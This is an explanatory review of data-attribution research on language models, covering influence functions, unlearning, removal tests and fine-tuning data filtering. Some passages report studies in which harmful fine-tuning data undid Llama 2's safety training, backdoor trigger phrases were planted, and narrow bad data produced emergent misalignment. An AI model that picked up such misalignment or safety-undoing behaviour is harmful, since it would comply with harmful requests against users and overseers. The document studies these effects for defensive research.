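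Matlin and colleagues computed the scores with TrackStar. They took the document gradients from the pretrained model and the question gradients from its instruction-tuned version, which follows the test format more reliably. They averaged the scores in each bin and converted the averages to z-scores, the number of standard deviations a bin lies above or below the average bin for that benchmark. The whole project, including the classification and the later unlearning, took about 37,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H200s or their equivalent.

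### What the map shows

The four benchmarks cover every combination of subject matter (social or scientific) and type of test (reasoning or knowledge). Both knowledge tests come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The third column of the table shows how closely each benchmark's 576 scores follow those of SocialIQA, and the last column gives the z-scores of the Literature and Customer Support bin.

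| Benchmark | Tests | Correlation with SocialIQA | Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | social reasoning | – | +16.00 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | social knowledge | 0.06 | −7.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | science reasoning | 0.22 | −1.92 |
| MMLU STEM | science knowledge | 0.09 | −5.75 |

The paper's main text gives correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among the other three benchmarks, which makes SocialIQA the outlier, even compared with the other social benchmark. Two figure captions put the lower end at 0.53, which fits the paper's other results better. Matlin and colleagues report that the average correlation among the three exceeds SocialIQA's average correlation with them by 0.52. SocialIQA's average is 0.12, so the average among the three must be about 0.64, which is impossible if all three correlations are at least 0.76. SocialIQA is still the outlier if the lower end is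 0.53, but by less than the main text's range implies.

SocialIQA gets its strongest support from the Customer Support format, with a z-score of 1.07, followed by Documentation and FAQ. The other three benchmarks get theirs from technical documentation, with z-scores of about 2.0 to 2.4. News articles score below average for all four.

Literature × Customer Support has the highest score of any bin for SocialIQA and negative scores for the other three benchmarks. Its name is misleading, since Matlin and colleagues describe the text as short questions and answers from book clubs, full of dialogue and averaging 245 words. A negative score means that the gradients of these documents point away from those of the benchmark's questions. Matlin and colleagues caution that this does not make the text harmful.

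For SocialIQA, the bin's z-score was 17.6 on the questions the model answered correctly and 4.5 on those it got wrong, as one would expect if this text helps the model reason well about people. The bin also had positive scores on all six main additional social tests. But book-club text can't fully explain the Customer Support format, because the History × Customer Support bin had strongly negative scores on the same six tests.

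The bin with a z-score of 16 accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, because the squares of the 576 z-scores add up to 576 and 16 squared is 256. Without that bin, SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks would rise to between about 0.35 and 0.37. SocialIQA would still differ from the others, but it would no longer be almost unrelated to them.

The bin also matters for the claim that social and scientific tasks differ more in reasoning than in knowledge. The evidence for this includes the largest gap between two benchmarks on any topic, which is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. The 0.91 is the gap for Literature, and a topic's score is the average over its 24 formats. Literature × Customer Support alone contributes (16.00 + 1.92) / 24, or 0.75, to that gap. The next largest gap for the reasoning pair is 0.67, for Travel, which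 is hardly different from 0.63. (Travel text favours the science benchmark, for no obvious reason.)

Matlin and colleagues later repeated the work on two other models with public training data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. They report that forgetting the flagged text still did selective damage in both models, but that the map differed for each corpus. The map therefore describes how one model used one corpus, and social reasoning may not draw on the same regions in other models.

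### Checking the map by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the flagged documents matter by training the pretrained model to unlearn some of them. Each training step makes the chosen documents harder for the model to predict and a broad sample from other topics easier. Training is supposed to stop when the chosen documents are as hard for the model to predict as scrambled copies of them.

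The experiment covered each of the 24 topics, with three random seeds per topic. In each pair of runs, one model forgot the topic's 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark, and the other forgot random documents from the same topic. If attribution finds the documents the benchmark most depends on, accuracy should fall further when the model forgets the high-influence documents. The table gives the median extra fall over the 72 pairs.

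| Benchmark | Extra fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 | about 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. The effect on MMLU STEM passes one significance test but fails another, and its interval includes zero. There is no clear effect on MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the supposedly influential ones.

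Even for SocialIQA, the effect is small compared with the model's starting accuracy of 80.3 per cent, but it may be more impressive than it looks. The paper's first version describes the random sets as equal in size to the targeted ones, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, gives 1,000 random documents against 200 targeted ones. Forgetting five times as many documents would normally do more harm, so if those figures are right, the targeted documents were at a disadvantage in the comparison.

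The comparison tests whether attribution can pick out important documents within a topic, but not whether the map correctly identifies which regions matter. Nobody has made the model forget the Literature × Customer Support bin by itself, since the unlearning was applied to whole topics. Matlin and colleagues leave unlearning individual bins to future work.

The paper's other experiments give the map itself only mixed support. When the model forgot 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, forgetting Education & Jobs did the most damage on average, although Literature had the highest score for SocialIQA. Forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting documents from a typical topic, or more.

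In another experiment, they measured how well the damage stayed on the intended benchmark by dividing the fall on SocialIQA by the average change on the other three. Forgetting the most influential documents in the highest-scoring topic gave a ratio of 8.6, while forgetting the most influential documents from the whole corpus gave 14.4, so using topics made the targeting worse. When they instead tried three candidate topics and kept the best one, topic-based forgetting was about twice as selective as ignoring topics for SocialIQA and 1.45 times as selective for MMLU STEM, but less selective for the other two benchmarks. This procedure needs trial runs of unlearning, so its success is not evidence that the map alone can identify the right topic.

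Attribution and unlearning disagreed most clearly on ToMBench, which tests whether a model understands what people think and mean. Making the model forget text about social life lowered its accuracy on questions about hints, faux pas and similar situations by 24 points on one measure and 12 on another, after subtracting the effect of a control. Forgetting science text had almost no effect. Attribution had given social life only a middling rank for these questions, and across the 24 topics there was no relationship between a topic's attribution score and the damage from forgetting it. The experiment had only nine results, from three kinds of question and three seeds, but here unlearning identified an important region that attribution had missed.

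Unlearning also differs from removing documents before training, because it measures the effect of damaging a finished model's grasp of them. A model might have learned to reason about people from novels and still get worse at it after forgetting advice columns, because it uses the same internal machinery for both. To find out whether a region was the source of an ability, one would have to pretrain a model without that region.

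### Other attempts to link abilities to kinds of text

Some researchers have come closer to that experiment by starting from a mechanism inside the model. A study of Mechanistic Data Attribution, whose abstract appears on the research-summary site ScienceToStartup, used influence functions to trace components of models in the open Pythia family to training samples. Removing or adding a small fraction of the high-influence samples changed how certain attention heads (components of the attention layers) emerged during training, while doing the same with random samples had no effect. Some of these heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text in the prompt and copy what followed it. Changing how these heads formed also changed the models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

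These interventions changed the training data, which gives better evidence of a cause than unlearning does. But the method requires researchers to have already identified a component and linked it to an ability, and nobody has done this for an ability as broad as social reasoning.

The Pythia study found that repetitive structured text, such as LaTeX and XML, acts as a catalyst for the mechanism. In a less prominent result, Matlin and colleagues found that political documentation had positive scores on all 12 of the social tests they compared, but its average score on the science controls was just as high. Both studies suggest that some text supports many abilities because of its form, whatever its subject. If so, a high score for a region doesn't show that the region supports that ability in particular.

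The dataset tags of Mo and colleagues can't be compared with the map, because they don't measure how much a dataset adds to accuracy on a benchmark.

### What the choice of benchmarks leaves out

The map has one column for each benchmark, and each benchmark tests only a narrow part of an ability. Of SocialIQA's 20 highest-scoring bins, 10 contain conversational or personal text and 10 contain reference material such as manuals and legal notices. NegotiationToM, which asks what the people in a negotiation want and believe, also tests social reasoning, but 18 of its top 20 bins contain reference material. Someone who mapped only NegotiationToM would conclude that social reasoning comes mostly from reference material.

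The model also has to be able to do the benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues checked that it beat chance on each additional test before interpreting the scores, and set aside several sets of questions that it failed. The map doesn't show how much total support an ability has. Because every benchmark's z-scores are constructed to have the same average and spread, an ability with hardly any support in the corpus would produce a map with contrasts as strong as those for a well-supported ability.

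Adding a benchmark takes fairly little compute once the document gradients exist, because TrackStar can reuse them. But someone has to think of the ability and write questions that test it. Until then, the ability has no column, even if a large part of the corpus supports it.

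## Tests where the true source is known

Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can retrain them without certain text instead of making a finished model unlearn it. They remove every example of one kind from the training data, confirm that the retrained model lacks the related ability, and check whether attribution on the original model picks out the removed examples.

### Removing a grammatical rule

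Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four rules of English grammar:

- Reflexive pronouns must match the noun they refer to: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Words such as "anymore", called negative polarity items, need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
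- Only some quantifiers can follow "there are": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- A question word must stay next to its noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" (linguists call this a wh-island effect).

The procedure was the same for each rule:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the construction and set them aside.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and a second model on the rest.
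3. Show both models pairs of sentences like those above. Keep the pairs for which the first model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the second model does not.
4. For each of these pairs, rank a sample of five million training sentences by attribution score, and count how many of the top ten are sentences that step 1 set aside. This percentage is the precision in the top ten.

Step 3 excludes cases where a model obeys a rule without having seen any examples of it. In those cases the examples were not the only source of the ability, so a method should not be penalized for ranking other sentences higher. The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing would score 50 per cent. There were 100 pairs for polarity items and 1,000 for each of the other rules.

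| Rule | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, examples removed | Pairs that only the full model got right | Pairs that only the second model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 |
| Polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 |
| "There are" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 |

Removing the examples brought accuracy down to about chance for three of the rules, but not for "there are", probably because the filter missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences, the filter caught 78 per cent of the real examples.

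The last column suggests that the results are noisy. The second model got 103 reflexive pairs right that the full model got wrong, though removing the examples of a rule should not teach it. Sindlinger and colleagues could not explain this. They trained only one model in each setting and shuffled the sentences separately for each, so some pairs may have changed for reasons unrelated to the removal. If so, some of the 354 pairs in the test also changed for unrelated reasons, and their source may lie outside the removed sentences.

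### What attribution found

The next table shows the precision in the top ten for three methods: comparing plain gradients with no curvature correction, TrackStar, and a version of K-FAC that works on compressed gradients.

| Rule | Plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Wh-islands | 37% | 15% | 50% |

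K-FAC did best on every rule. Plain gradients usually did worst, but they beat TrackStar by a wide margin on wh-islands. Adding EK-FAC's correction to K-FAC made little difference.

These figures depend on how researchers decide that a model knows a rule. The tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens, which lowers the probability of any sentence that contains it. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted for sentence length, only 222 reflexive pairs qualified, and K-FAC's precision on them rose to 46 per cent. Its precision on polarity items fell to 28 per cent, but only eight of those pairs were left.

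BM25 identified the removed reflexive sentences with 100 per cent precision. It matched the best attribution method on wh-islands and did worse on the other two rules. Its success with reflexives is little evidence of where the ability came from, because Sindlinger and colleagues had located those sentences by searching for the pronouns. The two sentences in a test pair differ only in the pronoun, so comparing them by keyword nearly repeats that search.

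In all these results, a training sentence's score is its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two test sentences have in common. Using the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings for "there are" and wh-islands, but the incorrect sentence was essential for reflexives and polarity items. Someone tracing an unfamiliar ability might not know which feature to vary, and so could not write the incorrect sentence.

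Most of the other sentences in the top ten had some grammatical connection to the rule. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could be indirect evidence, because its pronoun also has to match the noun. For polarity items, the list included sentences with a negation but no polarity item. Negation is common in English, so some of these matches would have turned up by chance.

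Even the correctly identified sentences often closely matched the test sentence in wording. At least 96 per cent of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. For polarity items, 70 to 79 per cent contained the same item, and most of the rest contained a different one, such as "ever" instead of "at all". Sentences with a different item are better evidence that the scores reflect a general rule.

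### Removing a fact

The same procedure worked less well for world knowledge, because removing the evidence for a fact from the training data often did not remove the fact from the model. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, each with a list of possible answers. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They considered only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for their main corpus and 3,221 for a 4.8-billion-token Wikipedia corpus.

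The retraining data left out every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact the full model knew. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, it also left out the sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent on the main corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on Wikipedia. The retrained Wikipedia model still knew 398 (60 per cent) of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model knew.

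Some of this is probably due to imperfect removal, since a text can refer to an entity in ways that a list of names and aliases misses. A model can also guess well from general expectations, for example about which countries are common answers. Removing sentences also helped with some facts. With "Warsaw" mostly gone from the corpus, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. In all, the retrained Wikipedia model gained 158 facts and lost 261 relative to the full model. As with the reflexives, some of the losses probably had causes other than the removal.

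On the facts that only the full model knew, the best precision in the top ten was 35 per cent for the main corpus and 26 per cent for Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. These figures somewhat understate the methods' precision, because they count only sentences that mention both entities as correct, even though the experimenters had also removed many that mention only one.

Two thirds of the Wikipedia sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned one of the entities without the other. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the last step of the scoring, which scales every gradient to the same length and so gives great weight to a single name in a very short sentence. Other sentences contained the relation but not the fact, such as one using "capital of" about another country.

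BM25 did worse than attribution on facts, partly because it searched using the difference between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so "Paris" was dropped from the search. BM25 did substantially better when it used the correct sentence alone.

### Stating a fact and making it more likely

Nobody can retrain a commercial-scale model without the relevant passages for each fact, so Chang and colleagues used two substitute measures. They checked whether a retrieved passage states the fact, and they measured how much one more training step on that passage raises the probability of the right answer. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then the whole pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model.

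| Search | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia, TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Wikipedia, sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% |
| Whole corpus, BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Whole corpus, TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Even the labelled sentences raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did, but this measure favours TrackStar. One training step on a passage changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to how well the passage's gradient aligns with the answer's, and TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected version of that alignment. The finished model may also gain little from a sentence if it already learned the fact from it. Chang and colleagues suspect this kind of saturation for the most common facts, for which TrackStar found fewer passages that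 stated the fact than it did for moderately common ones. The smaller increase from the labelled sentences is therefore weak evidence about where the model learned the fact.

Many of TrackStar's other passages suggest how a model might guess. The model correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different person named Alemayehu. For a question about a man's native language, the passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a question about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage listed a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. A few results made no sense, such as a podcast announcement for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

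The passages TrackStar retrieved contained the fact more often for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on text that contains the facts. However, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, found a supporting document in the top 500 for only 30 to 55 per cent of facts.

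The size of the search also affects the results, and a method that does well on a small test can be useless on a real corpus. Chang and colleagues measured where the first sentence stating a given fact appeared in the ranking produced by TRAK, an earlier gradient-based method. A fact scores 1 if that sentence comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on, and the scores are averaged over the facts. TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched only 300 candidate sentences per fact, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million.

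### Abilities that survive without direct examples

Studies of filtered corpora, which Sindlinger and colleagues review, give reasons to doubt the assumption behind removal tests that an ability depends on identifiable examples. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training data. The model still learned to accept it, which they attributed to related constructions in the remaining text. Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered examples of a range of grammatical phenomena out of an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and also concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence.

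Oba and colleagues (2024) found the opposite by adding evidence instead of removing it. They put invented words into the training text. Some appeared in sentences that directly showed their grammatical gender, such as one in which the invented word "loves herself". Others appeared only in indirect evidence, with more words before "herself", such as a sentence in which the invented word "helping the child loves herself". The models learned from the direct sentences but not from the indirect ones.

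These results may be compatible. Filtering rarely catches everything, and a model can score a little above chance by learning which words often occur near each other. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that these leftover cues could explain why the earlier models kept their abilities. In their larger experiments, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four rules. They chose those rules because each seemed likely to depend on specific examples, so the results may not extend to abilities such as reasoning. If an ability comes mainly from indirect evidence, there is no set of removed examples for attribution to find, so this kind of test cannot evaluate attribution for that ability.

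They also acknowledge that their models are small and all of one type, and that scoring only a sample of the corpus could miss important sentences.

### The case against influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported much worse results for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with LoRA adapters. They compared three gradient-based methods with a simple baseline that looks for training examples whose internal activations resemble the query's. The three methods were LiSSA, DataInf (a fast approximation for models with adapters), and a comparison of gradients with no curvature correction.

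In the first test, a few harmful examples undid the models' safety training. Llama 2 complied with 0.48 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. Yet for Llama 2 the gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first only 0.1 to 7.3 per cent of the time, below the 8 per cent expected from random choice. The baseline did so 97.7 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, all the methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92.5 per cent of the time.

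In the second test, the methods had to find training examples of the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or the same type of sum. For Llama 2, the gradient-based methods reached 98 to 99 per cent on sums but only 27 to 33 per cent on emotions, where the baseline reached 88.5 per cent. The third test used backdoors, which are phrases that make a model misbehave, and the methods had to find training examples with the same phrase as the query. The gradient-based methods did this 72 to 82 per cent of the time with one phrase in the data but only 16 to 43 per cent with five, while the baseline stayed above 95 per cent.

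The last two tests assume that the most similar examples were the most influential, which favours a baseline that measures similarity. Li and colleagues partly checked this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method chose. On two of the three classification datasets, the baseline's choices produced better models. The harmful-data test is harder to dismiss because the experiment shows which group of examples caused the behaviour.

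They offer three explanations for the failures. The first is the damping that makes the curvature matrix invertible. They argue that when a model has many parameters but curvature in only a few directions, damping dominates and the inverse is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix. The correction then has almost no effect, which would explain why LiSSA and plain gradients gave nearly the same results.

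The small number of curved directions does not by itself make the correction unimportant. With damping of 0.1, the correction multiplies a gradient by 10 in a flat direction, but by only 0.91 in a direction with a curvature of 1. The gradients of training examples tend to lie in the curved directions, so the correction can still matter a great deal. It disappears only if the damping is large compared with the curvature. Later results are mixed. K-FAC beat plain gradients on all four of the grammatical rules that Sindlinger and colleagues tested in pretraining. They also cite a fine-tuning study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) in which EK-FAC and plain gradients often did equally well.

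The second explanation is that the formula assumes fine-tuning has converged, but nobody knows when it has. As fine-tuning went on, the gradient-based methods had poor and unstable accuracy, while the baseline's accuracy stayed high.

Li and colleagues regard the third, that parameter changes do not track changes in behaviour, as the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance (0.13 on their measure), but only the harmful data changed how the model responded to harmful requests. This shows that distance is a bad guide to behaviour. But an influence score multiplies the change in the parameters by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal size in different directions can have very different scores. The experiment therefore does not show that influence functions fail for this reason.

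Li and colleagues suggest that earlier successes depended on the particular cases chosen. Their own tests also covered only three approximations and two models, used only fine-tuning with adapters, and did not include EK-FAC.

### Predicting the effect of removal

Finding the right examples is one test of a method. Another is whether its scores predict what would happen if one removed data. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures this for a given query:

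1. Choose a number of random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its documents. The total is the predicted effect of removing them.
3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the actual change in the query's loss.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

The word "linear" refers to the second step, which assumes that the effects of documents add up. An LDS of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random.

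In the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6 and the query 4, influence functions predict that removing the 6 lowers the log-probability by 1, and that removing the 2 or the 1 raises it by 1/3 or 2/3. The actual changes are a fall of 2.625 and rises of 0.375 and 0.5. The order is right, so the LDS for these three removals is 1, even though the biggest effect is more than twice as large as predicted. Influence scores that work for small removals can still have the wrong sign for larger ones. Removing the 1 and the 2 together should raise the log-probability by 1 according to the scores, but it actually lowers it by 1.5, because the estimate jumps past 4 to 6.

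### Attribution while an ability is forming

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used the LDS to test attribution while a model was learning two-step arithmetic. Half of the training text was from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four equally large families:

- worked examples, which set out each step in the same format as the test
- primitive facts, which are single sums such as 88 × 2 = 176
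- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in words
- code traces, which give the steps as lines of a program

The training data included single operations and several two-step orders, such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The models were tested on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 a third of the way through its training.

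Lee and colleagues computed the scores with MAGIC, which works backwards through every update of the training run. They first tried this on the whole run of an 86-million-parameter model. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can only hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so the calculation overflowed and 44.7 per cent of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 12 subsets per run.

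Short stretches of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues took copies of the 152-million-parameter model saved at four points in its training and trained each for another 100 steps on new text. They then retrained from the same copy 48 times, each time leaving out a different one per cent of the new text.

| Point in training | Problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS |
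|---|---|---|
| Before the ability | 0 | at least 0.99 |
| Ability appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
| Ability forming | 89 | at least 0.99 |
| Ability present | 174 | at least 0.99 |

The scores predicted the effects of removal almost perfectly, though least well when the model was just starting to solve problems. They worked even before the model could solve any problems, because MAGIC traces the loss on the answers, which can change slightly while every answer is still wrong. Comparing gradients at a single saved copy of the model, without following the training steps, gave an LDS near zero. For the smaller model, extending the stretch of training to 400 steps also reduced MAGIC's LDS to about zero, but those runs used smaller batches, so the length may not be the only cause.

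Each stretch covered 100 steps, compared with 91,553 in the main run. A valid score for such a stretch shows which text would help or harm the model at that point in training, but not which earlier text had shaped it.

### What carries over to another run

The rankings of individual 512-token blocks of text did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.01 and 0.09, which is close to chance. If this holds for larger models, a list of the most influential documents describes one training run and is weak evidence of what a model needs in order to learn the ability.

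The families were more consistent across runs. Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented among the 5 per cent of blocks that helped most. In the main model, their share of the most helpful blocks was 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the corpus. But they were just as over-represented among the 5 per cent that did most harm. The model was very sensitive to blocks from these families, which could help or harm it, and their average effect was close to zero.

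Lee and colleagues resumed training from the point where the ability was appearing, removing one family at a time to see which ones the model needed. When they removed random text instead, the model went on to solve 148 problems. It solved none without worked examples and 126 without primitive facts. Removing code traces or verbal procedures made little difference (139 and 144). Ranking the four families by the effect of removing them gave the same order as ranking them by over-representation, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

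Worked examples may matter partly because they share the test's format. On other problems, the models trained on arithmetic scored up to 99 per cent in notations they had practised, but at most 2 per cent when the same problems were written in ordinary English. The removal experiment therefore cannot distinguish learning to calculate from learning to fill in the format.

The text a model trained on before arithmetic also mattered. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, both without arithmetic, and then gave them the same 800 steps of maths training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Scores computed only within the maths phase passed the retraining check in both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but they left out the influence of the code, which had made the difference between the two models.

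## Changing fine-tuning data on the strength of attribution scores

Studies that score only fine-tuning data miss whatever pretraining contributed, but researchers can act on the scores by changing the high-scoring examples and fine-tuning again, which takes little enough compute to be practical. If attribution has found the examples behind a behaviour, changing them should change the behaviour.

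### Why fine-tuning is the easier case

A fine-tuning set is small enough to score in full and retrain on many times. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 64,000 examples, and *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee) used about 25,000. Fine-tuning runs are also easier to compare than pretraining runs because each starts from the same pretrained model, so fewer random differences can hide an effect. Luo and colleagues reduced these differences further by keeping the examples in the same order.

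Some methods use the scores to choose data for a new run. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes one of them, *LESS*, which compares the gradient of each candidate example with the gradients of a target set, using several saved copies of the model, and keeps the top 5 per cent. It uses cosine similarity so that long answers don't rank higher just because their gradients are large.

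Success with fine-tuning data doesn't show that a method would work on pretraining data. Ranking 25,000 examples is much easier than ranking a billion documents. Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability the model already had, so a few thousand examples that appear to teach the ability may only teach the model when to use it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used the older Qwen2 for one experiment because the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well.

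### A concept as the query

Explaining why a model has turned malicious requires tracing a general behaviour to its training data. Kowal and colleagues argue that a query made of one prompt and its answer biases the search towards training examples that share its wording, so they replaced the answer with a direction inside the model.

A model's activations at any one layer form a list of numbers, and researchers have found directions in them that correspond to traits such as flattery. To measure how strongly a trait is present, one multiplies the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the activations are (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the total is 2. Concept Influence puts this total into the influence function in place of the completion's log-probability:

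concept influence = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here v is the direction, a(x) is the list of activations on a test text x, and z is the training example. The score estimates how much giving z slightly more weight would strengthen the trait when the model processes x. The method still needs a test text, because activations depend on the input, and someone must first find the direction.

Kowal and colleagues tested filtering data by attribution score on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave in general. They used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each one, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the most or the least influential, and retrained. Another language model rated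 how evil the models' replies were, from 0 to 100.

Removing the most influential examples substantially lowered the rating for all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on each. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the rating rose about tenfold from a starting point near 1. Part of that rise is expected because half of the full dataset was harmless and a good ranking leaves that half out. The rise doesn't show that the top examples were much worse than other bad ones.

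The speed gain applies to two simpler methods, not to Concept Influence itself. Kowal and colleagues derived them by treating the curvature as the same in every direction and ignoring how parameter changes affect activations. Both methods just compare the direction with the training example's activations.

| Method | What it compares with the direction | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
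| Influence function | nothing (uses a test answer) | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | the example's gradient, corrected for curvature | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | activations on the training reply minus those on the model's own reply | 142 |
| Vector Filter | activations on the training reply | 57 |

Vector Filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function, even without counting the time the two slow methods need to estimate the curvature. But it can give a high score to a reply that the model would have written anyway, which would teach the model little. Vector Filter also sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like the evil replies they lead to.

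Vector Filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. If 5 per cent of the data is enough, either most of the examples were redundant for this ability or the model already had most of it.

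### Filtering ordinary fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee also planted misbehaviour in their training data. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each attribution method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| What chose the examples to remove | Share that were bad advice | Misaligned replies after retraining |
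|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a trained direction) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did barely better than random choice. It removed more bad examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misbehaviour, so the number of bad examples a method finds is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. The method that did best only reads the text, so it is hardly attribution. Bad financial advice is easy to recognise, so a reader can find it without looking inside the model.

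They then turned to ordinary data, a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. They picked seven behaviours that had appeared after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour they removed the top 10 per cent of examples, then the top 25 per cent. Refusal was the only behaviour for which this reliably worked better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10 per cent of the data didn't make the model tell users their feelings are valid any less often.

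Rosser and Lee also tested whether the examples that their best methods had ranked highest for refusal were enough to produce it. Fine-tuning a model only on coding problems didn't make it refuse more, but adding those examples to the fine-tuning data did.

These experiments show that success with planted data poorly predicts success with the data developers use. Filtering might still work at full scale, because the experiments used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

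### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Luo and colleagues suspected that filtering fails because removing an example is a weak way of using it. They targeted abstention, where a model declines to answer a question nobody can answer. They took 300 such questions from existing collections and had a language model write a suitable reply to each. They then used EK-FAC to rank the 64,000 examples by their influence on those replies, and took 1,600 examples (2.5 per cent) from each end of the ranking.

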